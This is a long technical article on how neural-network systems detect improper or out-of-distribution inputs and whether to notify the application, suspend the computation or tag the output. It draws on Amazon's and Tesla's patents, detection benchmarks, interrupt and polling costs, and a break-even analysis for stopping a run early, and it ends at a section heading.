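# What an AI system should do after it flags an improper input: notify the application, suspend the computation or tag the output

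## How an improper input is detected while a model is running

A neural network is a program that uses a large set of numerical weights to turn an input, such as a photograph or a sound recording, into an output. Its developers set those weights by training the network on examples. Inference means running the trained network on an input. The arithmetic works on any input in the right format, so the network returns an answer even when the input resembles none of its training examples, often with as high a confidence score as it gives a correct answer. Engineers add detectors to catch such inputs during inference, and must then decide what the system should do when a detector finds one.

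*Improper Neural Network Input Detection And Handling* (Huang, Heaton and colleagues, 2020), a patent application that Amazon filed in December 2018, gives the example of a network that has learned to recognise one particular cat from pictures of that cat and of other cats. An application, meaning the software that sends inputs to the network and uses its outputs, feeds it frames from a video, one of which shows a dog. The network returns the result that the cat is present, and the application tells its user so. The user cannot know that the result came from a picture the network was never built to handle. The patent was granted under the same title on 27 June 2023 as US 11,687,761 (Huang, Heaton and colleagues, 2023). It describes a circuit design but is not evidence that Amazon ever put the circuit into a chip.

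### What counts as improper

An improper input is one so unlike what the model was built for that the model's output cannot serve its intended purpose. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one unlike the training data. OOD inputs are the most common kind of improper input, but not every OOD input is improper, because a network may still answer correctly. For example, a cat recogniser trained on daylight photographs may well recognise a cat at dusk.

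Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, add a further boundary, the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which the designers intend a system to work. Their example is a traffic-sign reader in a car built for Europe. A Chinese sign lies outside the intended domain, while a rare European sign lies inside it but may still be OOD for the network if only a handful of training images showed it. The network may also have failed to learn a sign that the training images did cover, and a detector that measures distance from the training data is unlikely to detect that failure. OOD inputs can come from new objects or from faults and changed conditions, such as a camera that has started to blur, a mounting that vibrates more with age, a temperature reading in Fahrenheit where the software assumes Celsius,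 or heavier fog than the designers planned for.

A detector is a circuit or program that scores an input and raises a flag when the score passes a threshold. A flag on a proper input is a false alarm, and an improper input that raises no flag is a miss. Moving the threshold to reduce one kind of error increases the other.

After flagging an improper input, the system can notify the application or its user, either during the computation or along with the result. It can suspend the computation and either resume it later or abandon it. It can deliver the output with a tag marking it as possibly unreliable. Or it can switch to a fallback, a simpler or safer behaviour for when the model's output shouldn't be trusted. Withholding an answer is called abstaining, and handing the case to a person is called deferring.

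### Counting outliers in a layer

A network computes in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the products and passes the sum through an activation function to produce the unit's activation. A common activation function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. The activations of one layer become the inputs of the next. Early layers respond to simple features of an image, and later layers combine these into fewer, more specific features that the network uses to produce its final answer.

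The main circuit in the patent reads a layer's activations as they leave the part of the chip that applies the activation function. It needs two numbers prepared in advance. Someone runs the trained network on its training data and stores the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of that layer's activations. During inference, a bank of subtractors takes μ away from every activation x, and a bank of comparators checks whether the difference is larger than k standard deviations in either direction. An activation is an outlier when

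|x − μ| > kσ

A counter then adds up the outliers. If their number C exceeds a count threshold T, the circuit flags the input.

For example, in a layer with 10,000 activations, μ = 0.5, σ = 0.1 and k = 3, any activation below 0.2 or above 0.8 is an outlier. In a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, about 0.27 per cent of values lie more than three standard deviations from the mean, so a proper input should produce about 27 outliers. If the application has set the threshold T at 200 and a picture produces 900 outliers, the circuit raises a flag.

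The application supplies both k and T, and Huang and colleagues allow different values for different purposes and users. This suits their intended setting, a cloud service where many customers run different networks on the same hardware. An application that can tolerate an occasional wrong label may raise T to avoid false alarms, while another may lower T and accept more of them.

In the patent, the circuit can also combine outlier counts from several layers. Early layers may produce many outliers even on proper inputs because they respond to a wide range of features, so their counts would obscure the more informative counts from later layers in a plain total. The circuit therefore keeps a separate count for each layer (C₁, C₂, C₃, ...), multiplies each by a weight, and compares the weighted sum with the threshold. Suppose a proper input gives counts of 900, 60 and 5 in three successive layers,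 and an improper one gives 950, 200 and 60. The plain totals, 965 and 1,210, differ by only a quarter. With weights of 0.1, 1 and 5, the totals become 175 and 595, which a threshold of 200 separates easily.

### Where the bell curve fails

The estimate of 27 outliers assumes that activations are Gaussian, but a ReLU's outputs are not. If its inputs follow a Gaussian centred on zero, half of its outputs are exactly zero and none are negative. The lower limit, μ − 3σ, is negative, so no activation can fall below it. About 1.6 per cent of activations lie above μ + 3σ, because the upper tail is longer than that of a Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation. An ordinary input would therefore produce roughly 158 outliers among 10,000 activations, which is close to the threshold of 200.

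A flat distribution causes the opposite problem. If training activations are spread evenly over a range, none of them lies more than 1.73 standard deviations from the mean, so a three-sigma limit also passes activations well outside that range. According to the patent, thresholds are hard to choose when the training data have a wide and fairly uniform distribution. If nothing is assumed about the distribution's shape, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that at most one ninth of values lie more than three standard deviations from the mean. That allows up to 1,111 outliers in 10,000 values, so a count of 900 doesn't prove that an input is improper unless the usual count for proper inputs is known.

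Units in a layer also tend to react together, because many respond to related features. The outlier count therefore varies more between proper inputs than it would if each activation varied independently. An engineer can avoid these problems by running the network on proper inputs held back from training, recording the outlier counts, and setting T above most of them.

### Comparing whole distributions

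The patent also describes tests that compare the layer's activations as a whole with the stored reference instead of counting outliers. The simplest computes the mean m and standard deviation s of the activations from the current input. The circuit flags the input if m differs from μ by more than a first threshold. Otherwise, it checks whether s differs from σ by more than a second threshold. Both checks are needed. If the 900 outliers in the worked example fell equally far on either side of 0.5, with the rest of the layer unchanged, the mean would stay the same, but the standard deviation would rise from 0.10 to at least 0.13.

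A finer test sorts the activations into bins and compares the two histograms by their Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. The patent's text attaches the labels P and Q first to one histogram and then to the other. Write r(b) instead for the share of reference activations in bin b, and o(b) for the share of activations observed on the current input. The patent's formula is then

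D = Σ r(b) · ln( r(b) / o(b) )

with the sum running over all bins. D is zero when the histograms match, and the circuit flags the input when D exceeds a threshold.

The swapped labels matter because the order of the two distributions changes the result. If the worked example is reduced to two bins, "within three standard deviations" and "outside", the reference shares are 0.9973 and 0.0027, and the observed shares are 0.91 and 0.09. The patent's formula gives D ≈ 0.08. Exchanging r and o gives 0.23, because the formula then weights each bin by its observed share. A designer who wants to catch activations that were rare in training might prefer the exchanged version. A threshold tuned for one order is wrong for the other, and with either order an empty bin in the denominator makes the result infinite unless the circuit adds a small constant.

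When the circuit stores one mean and one standard deviation, or one histogram, for a whole layer, all of these tests measure how large the activations are but not which units produced them. If a dog activates different units from a cat, but by the usual amounts, the layer's mean, standard deviation, outlier count and histogram can all stay the same.

### A measured relative of the circuit

The patent gives no error rates. The nearest thing to a test of its idea is *OBSAN* (Chen, Yuan and Wang, 2023), software that inserts range checks into compiled neural networks. Its forward detector also counts activations outside a normal range and flags the input when the count passes a threshold, but it stores a separate range for each unit and each class of answer, running from the lowest to the highest activation in training. *OBSAN* sets these ranges from nine tenths of the training data. It then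 treats the remaining tenth as new proper inputs and counts the out-of-range activations each one causes. It sets the threshold three tenths of the way from the smallest of these counts to the largest.

The detector was tested on three image classifiers with between 7,162 and 26,570 units, which had learned to sort small pictures into ten classes. False alarm rates ranged from 1.1 to 2.5 per cent. When random noise replaced parts of a picture, the detector missed 0.06 per cent of the damaged images on one network, 0.3 per cent on another and 10.6 per cent on the third. These are good results for such a simple method, but converting the networks to 8-bit integer arithmetic, a common way to save resources on small devices, raised the miss rate for damaged images to between 25 and 61 per cent.

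Detection was much worse for unfamiliar classes, which the researchers tested with chest X-rays. These look nothing like the training pictures, yet their outlier scores mostly overlapped with those of normal inputs. A second detector, which examines gradients (how the output would respond to small changes in the weights), did somewhat better but still missed 55 to 78 per cent of the X-rays, with a false alarm rate of 6 to 9 per cent. The dog shown to the cat recogniser also belongs to an unfamiliar class, so if the patent's circuit behaves at all like its software counterpart, it would be more likely to detect a broken camera than the dog.

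The unoptimised forward checks also made inference 52 to 169 per cent slower. Dedicated comparators on a chip could run these checks alongside the main arithmetic and avoid much of that delay, but they would take up some chip area.

### Early layers and late layers

How early the system can flag an improper input depends on which layer it checks. Checking the first layers lets it suspend the computation before most of the work is done. A check on the last layer comes when the output is almost ready, but it can use more information because the later activations represent what the picture shows.

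The weighted count falls between the two. Counts are never negative, so with positive weights the running total never decreases, and a circuit can flag the input as soon as the total crosses the threshold. In the three-layer example above, the improper input's total is 95 after the first layer and 295 after the second, so it passes the threshold of 200 before the third layer runs. Heavier weights on late layers delay the flag.

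In experiments on image networks, detection has mostly worked best at late layers. Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025), in *Mysteries of the Deep*, computed a detection score at each layer of several widely used networks. Most networks detected OOD images best at or near the final layer, and early layers alone detected them poorly. Averaging the scores of a few well-chosen layers helped some networks a good deal. For one version of CLIP, a network that matches images with written descriptions, it cut the average miss rate from 45.6 to 29.0 per cent at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. The average also fell for a second version of similar size, which divides each image into smaller patches, although misses rose on one of the four image sets. Every combination they tried included the final layer, so the improved score can't be used to stop the computation early.

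Corrupted images can be easier to detect in a network's earlier layers than in its last. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary photographs with corrupted copies, using small auxiliary networks to re-express the activations of several layers as a few active features each. In the fourth and seventh layers of one network, the corrupted images formed visible clusters of their own, but by the last layer they had largely merged with the ordinary ones. Presumably a network that has learned to recognise objects despite noise and blur discards the evidence of both before the last layer. Pictures of surface textures also stood out best in earlier layers, while one set of unfamiliar objects stood out best in the last.

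The best layer to check also depends on the kind of image. In *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation* (2026), a study of medical images, early layers gave the strongest results on a set of tissue slides. An engineer who is mainly worried about a failing sensor has good reason to check early layers, while one worried about unfamiliar objects needs to check later ones. The patent's preference for later layers makes sense for detecting an unfamiliar object, such as the dog, but may miss a degraded image, such as a blurred photo of a cat.

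### How well detectors performed in 2025 and 2026

Researchers usually compare detectors by the share of improper inputs they miss when the threshold is set so that 5 per cent of proper inputs raise false alarms. They call this the false positive rate at 95 per cent true positive rate, because they count accepting an input as the positive result. The miss rate alone does not determine how often a flag is right, because that also depends on how common improper inputs are.

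The hardest recent test comes from *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026). ImageNet-1k is a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and some of its validation images are mislabelled. Rozumnyi and colleagues reviewed 2,597 images that an earlier re-labelling could not assign to any class, and kept the 655 in which annotators agreed on a definite object from outside the 1,000 classes. One, originally labelled an electric ray, shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish. More than half of the 655 show close relatives of the originally labelled class, such as another breed or a sister species.

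The table gives the miss rates for EVA02-L, the most accurate of the eight conventional classifiers that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested. The rate for each set of images comes from whichever of 21 detectors did best on that set. Nobody can make that choice in advance for unforeseen inputs.

| Improper images | Misses at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|
| Plants (iNaturalist) | 1.2% |
| Varied photographs (OpenImage-O) | 5.8% |
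| Hand-checked unfamiliar classes (NINCO) | 16.9% |
| Surface textures (Textures) | 21.2% |
| Classes close to ImageNet's own (SSB hard) | 33.1% |
| Look-alikes from inside ImageNet (Fi-ImageNet-1k) | 65.0% |

The same network and pool of detectors thus miss about one improper image in eighty or two in three, depending on the kind of image. The look-alikes were chosen to be hard to detect, so a service whose improper inputs are mostly accidental screenshots should miss far fewer than 65 per cent of them. A service that identifies fish should not count on a lower miss rate, because its improper inputs may closely resemble its proper ones.

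Using a larger or more accurate classifier helped little, and the best of the eight still missed 64.4 per cent. Models that compare an image with written class names did better when the researchers added names of things outside the 1,000 classes for the image to match instead. When a language model supplied 20 near relatives of every class, the best of these models missed about 51 per cent, the lowest figure for any usable combination. Misses fell to 6 per cent when the researchers added the true names of the 522 kinds of object in the test, though nobody could do that in practice. The network's internal description of the image is therefore good enough to distinguish the barb from the ray, but the detector lacks a list of the other things it might be shown.

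Results on one kind of image also transfer poorly to another. In *SABRE* (2026), a detector called MCM, which relies on how well an image matches the known class names, scored 97.7 on natural photographs, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 50 is chance. On tissue images it scored 31.2. A detector called Energy, which uses the classifier's raw output scores, fell from 98.5 to 43.6. Scores below chance mean that the detector tended to rate proper tissue images as more anomalous than the real outliers, so a system acting on its flags would do worse than one acting at random. Detectors that measure how far an image lies from the bulk of the training data held up on tissue. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) similarly reports that the best detector changes with the domain of the images. It also documents a picture in a supposedly OOD set that nearly duplicates one in ImageNet. A detector that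 correctly accepts such a picture is marked as having missed an outlier.

How a network was trained also affects detection. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) ran 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on the same images but with different recipes. Detection improved with classifier accuracy up to the level of the standard recipe. Past that point it declined slightly, because some techniques that raise accuracy, such as blending training images together, compress the activations and make proper and OOD inputs look more alike. No detector was best for every version. Changing the recipe tended to hurt detectors that depend on the size of particular activations more than those that use distances or broader statistics. The patent's outlier count was not among the 21, but it depends directly on activation sizes, so it may be sensitive to the recipe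 too. A customer who retrains a network would at least have to recompute μ and σ and recheck the thresholds.

Krumpl and colleagues also looked at which proper inputs a detector confuses with OOD ones. The oldest and simplest method flags an input when the classifier's top confidence score is low. It scored 90.7 (again, 50 is chance) at separating OOD images from proper images that the network had classified correctly, but only 67.7 at separating them from proper images that the network had misclassified. Many of its false alarms are therefore on inputs that the network got wrong, which a user may want flagged anyway.

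Thresholds and other settings remain a weak point. Engineers often tune a detector on a sample of images chosen to represent unknown inputs. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, found that performance can vary significantly with the sample chosen. An application using the patent's circuit could partly avoid this problem by setting T from proper inputs alone, at an acceptable false-alarm rate. The miss rate would still be unknown, since it depends on improper inputs the application has yet to receive.

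## Notifying the application

A notice is the mildest response to a flag because it changes neither the computation nor the output and lets the application decide what to do. Huang and colleagues allow the detector to send one during the computation, with the result, or both. They don't specify what the application then does, and its options depend on when the notice arrives.

### During the computation or with the result

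Suppose the cat recogniser takes 20 milliseconds per video frame, and the detector flags a frame after 8. If the detector notifies the application immediately, the application can cancel the run and save the remaining 12 milliseconds of computation. A camera that delivers a frame every 33 milliseconds won't have a new one ready yet, so cancelling would save energy and free the chip for other work but wouldn't produce an answer any sooner. If the input is a photograph from a user, the application can ask for another one immediately.

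The application can also wait, which makes sense when false alarms are common. Cancelling on a false alarm throws away a good answer, and the network usually has to run again from the start to get it back.

An early notice is based on partial evidence. If the detector uses the weighted outlier count, an early flag still stands at the last layer. If it tests a single layer's mean or histogram, the flag may not hold, because several layers that look normal may follow one that looks unusual. An input that triggers no early notice may still trigger the detector at a later layer. To get the full benefit of the detector, an application has to hold the result until the last check has finished.

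A notice that comes with the result saves no computation, but it gives the application the answer and the warning together. The application can discard the answer, show it with a caution, fetch a new input or ask the user whether the picture shows a cat. Huang and colleagues want users to be able to judge how reliable an output is, which they can do only if the application passes the notice on. For an application with no time pressure, this later notice is the simpler choice because the application doesn't need a way to cancel a run.

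### A signal path in a vehicle

Tesla's patent application *System And Method For Handling Errors In A Vehicle Neural Network Processor*, filed in November 2017 (Hsiong, Talpes and colleagues, 2019), describes in more detail how a notice gets from the detector to the software. The chip can run up to 32 networks, for example one for the front camera and another for the rear. Each network has its own status registers, small on-chip stores that other hardware can read. They record whether the network is pending, running or finished, the memory location of its current result, and a 16-bit error code. Each network also has two output pins. The chip signals on the completion pin when a result is ready and on the error pin when a detector reports a fault.

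Suppose a stored number changes by accident while the front-camera network is running. The chip keeps parity bits, which record whether a group of bits holds an odd or even number of ones. A detector finds that the parity bits no longer match the data and reports this to the chip's controller. The front-camera network's status register then holds the error code, and the controller sends a signal on that network's error pin to an interrupt handler, a component outside the network processor that responds to such signals. The system reads the register to identify the type of error and chooses a remedy.

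The two pins work independently, so an error signal can arrive before the computation finishes. The handler can act at once, for instance by terminating the network, or wait for the completion signal. In the patent application, the choice depends on the type of error. If an instruction is invalid, the network stops immediately so that the system can reload the program. If the chip freezes, it reboots. If data are corrupted, the run continues and its result is marked as tainted. The response must be fast in all these cases, because input from a fast-moving car can become outdated within a few hundredths of a second.

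Tesla's detectors mainly catch corrupted data and hardware faults, not unfamiliar scenes. They check for failed memory requests, damaged data, illegal instructions, arithmetic faults such as division by zero, and parts of the chip that have stopped responding. A sharp, correctly transmitted picture of an animal the network has never seen would pass all these checks. Even a damaged camera frame might pass, because sensor data may carry no error-detection code, which Hsiong and colleagues attribute to the short time the data stay in memory. The path could still serve a detector like Amazon's, since the patent application allows for other kinds of detector and an unfamiliar input would need only its own error code.

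Amazon's published software for its current AI chips has no status code for input unlike the training data. *nrt_status.h*, from Amazon's cloud division AWS, lists a code for invalid input, but its examples are malformed inputs, such as an array of the wrong size. Other codes cover timeouts, hardware faults and runs that produced NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined calculation). The eleven codes for Nvidia's TensorRT inference software in Docs.rs' *Enum ErrorCode* don't cover unfamiliar input either. A developer who wants notices about unfamiliar inputs on these chips would therefore have to add a detector and define the message.

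### What to put in a notice

An application cannot determine what was wrong with an input from an error signal alone. The table shows what a more detailed notice could contain, using the improper input from the three-layer example in the previous section.

| Item | Example | How the application can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Which input | Frame 4,812 from camera 2 | Set aside the right result |
| Which test failed | Weighted outlier count | Tell unfamiliar content from a memory fault |
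| By how much | 595; threshold 200; usual score 175 | Treat borderline cases differently |
| At which layer | Largest excess at layer 3 | Look for a likely cause |
| Whether a result will follow | Yes, when the run completes | Wait, or move on |

Identifying the input matters most when several inputs are in progress at once. Tesla's registers identify the network, but if the application has already sent the next frame, it also needs the identity of the frame that caused the error.

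The margin is meaningful only relative to the score of a proper input. A proper input in this example already scores 175, so a score of 210 is barely unusual even though it passes the threshold. The margin also depends on when the notice is sent, since the score would be only 295 in a notice sent after the second layer.

An excess in early layers may mean that the image is degraded, and one in late layers may mean that the object is unfamiliar, but the pattern varies between networks. Amazon's circuit already stores the count for each layer, so including the counts in the notification would take little extra work.

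The last item prevents an application from waiting for an answer that won't come. AWS already makes part of this distinction, with one code for a run that completed with numerical errors and another for invalid input.

The first signal need not include all this detail. Huawei's AI chips return a short numerical code, and Huawei's *aclnn Return Codes* directs developers to a second function call for the full message. This keeps the first signal small and quick to handle, and an application that only needs to discard the result can skip the second call.

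### Interrupts, polling and error returns

An interrupt makes a processor pause its current program, save its place and run a handler. With polling, the application repeatedly checks a register or memory location for a notification. An error return is a code that the application receives when its inference request ends.

*Extended User Interrupts (xUI)* (Aydogmus, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports how long such notifications take. A signal, the operating system's usual way of interrupting an ordinary program, took about 2.4 microseconds on a 2-gigahertz processor. A notification received by polling took about 100 processor cycles, or 0.05 microseconds at that speed. However, a polling program also spends time on every check that finds nothing, whereas interrupts take no processor time until an event occurs.

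Flags should be fairly rare, which favours interrupts. If an application processes 1,000 inputs a second, the detector flags 50 of them and each signal takes 2.4 microseconds, the signals together use 0.012 per cent of one processor's time.

Polling can be better for very short computations. Shahidzadeh and Shannon (2026), in *Operating System Support for Accelerators as First-Class Compute Elements in Heterogeneous Systems*, compared polling with interrupts for reporting that a specialised chip had finished its work. Their software predicts how long each run will take, polls during short runs and uses an interrupt for long ones. On their test board, the best switching point was 5 microseconds, close to the measured time for handling an interrupt. A network that takes 20 milliseconds to run is far above that threshold.

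Their software also disables the interrupt while it polls. On a chip that used one interrupt for both completion and errors, this would block error notices too. With Tesla's separate pins, software could poll for completion and leave the error interrupt on.

Slow polling delays notifications. AWS's *Neuron Monitor User Guide* describes a tool that collects error counts every five seconds by default. In its sample output, a run takes about 11 milliseconds, so about 450 runs could finish one after another between two readings. The tool also reports only how many runs failed, without identifying their inputs. These counts are enough for an engineer monitoring a group of servers, but an application cannot use them to hold back a particular answer.

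An error return works well when the notice can come with the result, because the application can check the error code before using the output. But it can't deliver a notice mid-computation unless the call ends early.

### Notices that nobody handles

All three methods work only if someone has written code to handle the notice. MediaTek's *Neuron RunTime API V1*, a guide to the chip maker's inference software, requires developers to check the value returned by one of the software's set-up functions. A program that skips such a check can continue as if the call had succeeded.

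Exceptions are harder to overlook, because an unhandled exception normally stops the program. AWS uses them in a Python interface to its chips, but a single catch-all handler can intercept every error the interface raises. If that handler only logged errors and continued, it would treat a notice about an improper input the same way as a missing file or a mismatched input.

A safer default is for the inference software to hold back flagged results until the application registers a handler. But at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, an application without a handler would lose one in twenty of its answers to proper inputs.

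### Notices that arrive too late

An error handler is no use if the application has already acted on the result, which can happen when the error and completion signals use separate pins. If a detector finds a fault near the end of a run, the completion signal may reach the software first, and an application that fetches the result immediately will use it before the error handler runs.

The application can avoid this by reading the status register before the result, provided the chip finishes its checks before signalling completion. This delays the result until the slowest detector has finished. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 0.3 metres during every 10 milliseconds of delay. With AWS's default five-second interval, the car would cover 150 metres between readings.

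A late notice matters more when the application can't undo what it has done. A photo application can remove a wrong label a moment after showing it, but a vehicle can't undo hard braking, so the notice has to arrive before the vehicle brakes.

### Retrying the same bad input

Many programs respond to an error by trying again. Hsiong and colleagues' remedies include restarting the computation, either from the beginning or from a saved point partway through. Tesla's later patent, *System and method for handling errors in a vehicle neural network processor* (2023), claims three remedies: retrying the network, running it on subsequent input, and rebooting the processor.

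Retrying makes sense for the faults that Tesla's detectors catch. If a bit flipped by accident, a second run with fresh data will probably succeed. But if the cat recogniser receives the same picture of a dog again, the same weights will produce the same activations, apart from small rounding differences on some hardware, and the detector will flag the picture again.

If an application retries up to three times per flag and its detector flags 5 per cent of inputs, it does up to 15 per cent more work. If a broken camera makes every frame improper, the workload can quadruple without producing anything useful. Retrying with a slightly altered picture, such as a different crop, also raises the miss rate if the application accepts the first attempt that passes, because each attempt gives an improper input another chance to fall below the threshold.

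Error codes can help prevent pointless retries. Huawei's *aclError* groups codes by cause, with separate ranges for faulty program logic, insufficient resources, service problems such as a full queue, and internal faults that users must report to technical support. Retrying is reasonable when a queue is full, since it may clear by itself, but faulty logic will fail every time. A notice about an improper input belongs with the errors that need a change, and should indicate that the application needs to fetch a new input instead of resending the old one.

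### Notices that get switched off

At 30 frames a second, a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent produces 5,400 false notices an hour. A developer may well switch off all notices, including the true ones.

The Linux operating system had a similar problem with hardware errors. Intel processors can send an interrupt when they correct a memory error. Red Hat's *The constant logging of "kernel* explains that a persistent fault can trigger so many interrupts that the processor has trouble doing useful work. Linux therefore turned the interrupts off when more than 15 arrived within about a second, and polled for errors until they became less frequent.

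Luck (2023), in *x86/mce*, removed that code for two reasons. The code silenced every error source that the affected processor managed, although usually only one was causing the storm. The same interrupt also signaled errors that the hardware had failed to correct, which need prompt attention. Luck's replacement leaves the interrupt on but raises the threshold for the source causing the storm to 32,749 corrected errors, and Linux polls that source once a second. The higher threshold doesn't apply to uncorrected errors, so those still trigger an interrupt.

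The same approach would suit improper inputs. Under the old Linux rule, a broken camera that produced 30 flags a second would have silenced the notices from every other camera on the same processor. A better design would combine the broken camera's notices into a periodic summary and continue to send the other cameras' notices individually. Some limit is necessary anyway, because notice queues have finite space. AWS has a status code for a notification queue that has overflowed.

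### Who should see the notice

An attacker can also use a visible notice to learn whether the detector caught a particular input. But if the application hides the notice, honest users may rely on a wrong answer with no reason to doubt it. The cat application should show the notice, because an attacker gains little from it and every user benefits. The case for hiding the details is stronger where people have a strong incentive to get past the detector, as in fraud screening.

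The two needs conflict less than they seem to, because users and developers need different parts of the notice. A user needs to know that the answer may be wrong and that another photograph might help. The score, threshold and layer are useful mainly to the developer, so the application can keep them in a private log. A plain warning still reveals that the detector flagged the input, but it reveals much less about how close the input came to passing.

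## Suspending the computation

Suspending the computation goes further than notifying the application, because the chip stops processing the flagged input. In the circuit that Huang and colleagues describe, each layer's outputs go into an on-chip buffer. A controller then loads the next layer's weights and sends them, with the buffered outputs, to the arithmetic units. When the detector flags an input, it signals the controller, which doesn't start the next layer.

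Suspending the computation is meant to avoid wasting time on a shared processor. In a cloud service, if the cat recogniser stops an invalid inference early, the 12 milliseconds it saves can be used to process another customer's picture.

### Where a run can stop

The end of a layer is a convenient place to stop because the layer's outputs are complete. Some layers depend closely on one another, so *UniExit* (Guan, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) groups layers into stages and allows a run to end only between stages. A stage may be a block of several layers in an image network or a single layer in a language model. Stopping inside a stage could disrupt operations that the chip is running in parallel.

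Some hardware can stop partway through a layer. *Mutable Inference* (2026) describes a chip that interrupts background learning to make urgent predictions. Its arithmetic units pause the learning at the end of a block of additions, when every product is already in a running total and no unfinished multiplication needs saving. A detector that reads whole layers would gain little from this, since it gets no new data until a layer finishes.

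### Pausing and abandoning

A system can reuse a run's memory at once if it abandons the run, but it has to save some state if it will resume the run later. *PREMA* (Choi and Rhu, 2019) identifies this state for a simulated chip modelled on Google's TPU, a processor built for neural networks. The weights don't change during inference, so the chip has to save only the activations computed so far. It has 8 megabytes of on-chip memory for activations and can write 358 gigabytes a second to main memory, so saving the activations takes about 22 microseconds when that memory is full. Choi and Rhu report delays of up to several tens of microseconds, compared with several milliseconds for a typical inference. Saving and restoring would add less than 1 per cent to the running time of the 20-millisecond cat recogniser.

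Pausing is worthwhile when the run is likely to resume. *ModelLess* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lends the processors of idle language-model services to low-priority work and takes them back when traffic returns. Pausing the interrupted requests produced 22 per cent more text for the same processor time than aborting them and restarting later, but each policy was tested only once, for four hours, on one eight-processor machine.

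Those requests were all valid, so every one had to finish eventually. The computation on a flagged input has to finish only if something overturns the flag, such as a slower, more accurate detector or a person who checks the picture. If the application would reject the input anyway, the saved activations just take up memory. A resumed run also needs an instruction to ignore the earlier flag. Otherwise a detector that uses the weighted outlier count will stop it again at the next layer, because the total is still above the threshold.

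### How much computation stopping saves

Take the cost of a full pass through the network as 1, and let

- c be the cost of running the detector,
- a be the share of the work already done when the detector raises a flag,
- f be the share of inputs that are improper,
- d be the detection rate, the share of improper inputs that raise a flag,
- e be the false-alarm rate, the share of proper inputs that raise a flag.

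Without any stopping, each input costs 1 + c. The detector flags a share f·d of all inputs correctly and a share (1 − f)·e by mistake, and each flag saves the remaining work, 1 − a. The average cost per input is therefore

C = 1 + c − (1 − a)[f·d + (1 − f)·e]

This counts a false alarm as a saving, which is right only if nobody needs the answer. If the application reruns each false alarm from the start with the detector off, the average work rises by (1 − f)·e. Each false alarm then wastes a, the work the chip did before it stopped.

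Suppose the detector uses 1 per cent as much computation as a full pass, flags inputs 40 per cent of the way through the pass, catches 90 per cent of improper inputs and wrongly flags 1 per cent of proper ones. The table shows each change in computation as a percentage of a full pass.

| | 2% of inputs improper | 30% of inputs improper |
|---|---|---|
| Running the detector | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| Work skipped on improper inputs | −1.08 | −16.20 |
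| Work skipped on false alarms | −0.59 | −0.42 |
| Rerunning false alarms | +0.98 | +0.70 |
| Net change | +0.31 | −14.92 |

A factory camera that rarely sees anything unexpected would lose about 0.3 per cent, while a public service that receives many unsuitable photographs would save about 15 per cent. Suspension breaks even when 2.6 per cent of inputs are improper. If the system pauses flagged computations and resumes them after false alarms, instead of rerunning them, the break-even point falls to about 1.9 per cent, ignoring the small overhead of saving state.

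These are favourable assumptions. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the usual setting for comparing detectors, the system breaks even only when 5.4 per cent of inputs are improper. The amount of computation the detector uses matters more. *LEAP* (2026) reports that checking a language network after every layer, to see whether it could finish early, added about 22 per cent to the computation needed for inference. That overhead would raise the break-even point in the example to 42 per cent. The unoptimised software checks in *OBSAN* slowed inference by at least 52 per cent, and an overhead of 52 per cent would raise the break-even point to 96 per cent. Dedicated circuits like Amazon's, or checks at only one or two layers, are therefore almost essential if the aim is to save computation.

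Energy savings can be smaller than the formula's estimate. *Predictive Exit* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2022) points out that a processor that finishes early still draws power while it waits for the next input, through transistor leakage and parts such as fans. Stopping saves the most energy when other work is waiting.

### Detecting OOD inputs before the last layer

Under the formula, an earlier flag is better, but many detectors read the last layer or the one before it, when almost all the work is done. Researchers have tried earlier detection in early-exit networks, which have extra classifiers, called exits, partway through. To save time on easy inputs, such a network usually returns an answer as soon as an exit is confident enough. *Beyond Greedy Exits* (Bajpai and Hanawal, 2025) warns that an exit can be overconfident in a wrong class and that fixed confidence thresholds work badly when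 inputs change after deployment. The network could therefore return a confident wrong answer for an improper input before the input reaches a detector at a later layer, so each exit needs its own check.

*EARLIN* (Nimi, Arefeen et al., 2021) places the detector within the first tenth of the neural network. In the prototype, a desktop computer runs those layers and sends the picture to a cloud server only if the detector accepts it. The local check took 33 milliseconds on average, the round trip to the server took 187, and the server's computation took 48. Rejecting a picture locally therefore saves about 235 milliseconds, most of which would be spent communicating with the server.

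Nimi and colleagues measured a detection rate of 92.6 per cent. With that rate and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, their formula for average delay breaks even when about 10 per cent of the pictures are OOD. At 30 per cent, the average delay falls by 17 per cent. But they count a false alarm as a finished request, so a user who had to send the picture again would wait longer than this average implies.

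EARLIN's detection rates, between 92.6 and 99.3 per cent, would probably be lower on other kinds of picture. The test used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of pictures in 10 and 100 classes, as proper inputs, and larger photographs shrunk to the same 32 by 32 pixels as OOD ones. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Layer Adaptive Deep Neural Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection*, found that a common way of shrinking such photographs leaves jagged artefacts that make them easy to detect. They trace this shrinking method to several earlier works, including ODIN, whose public collection supplied EARLIN's test pictures. Early layers respond to this kind of fine detail. On one set of scenes, EARLIN missed 2 per cent of the pictures with a ResNet-34 network. Wang and colleagues shrank the same set more carefully, and their detector missed 37 per cent with the same type of network. The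 detectors also differ, so the artefacts may explain only part of the gap.

### MOOD and stopping at the first flag

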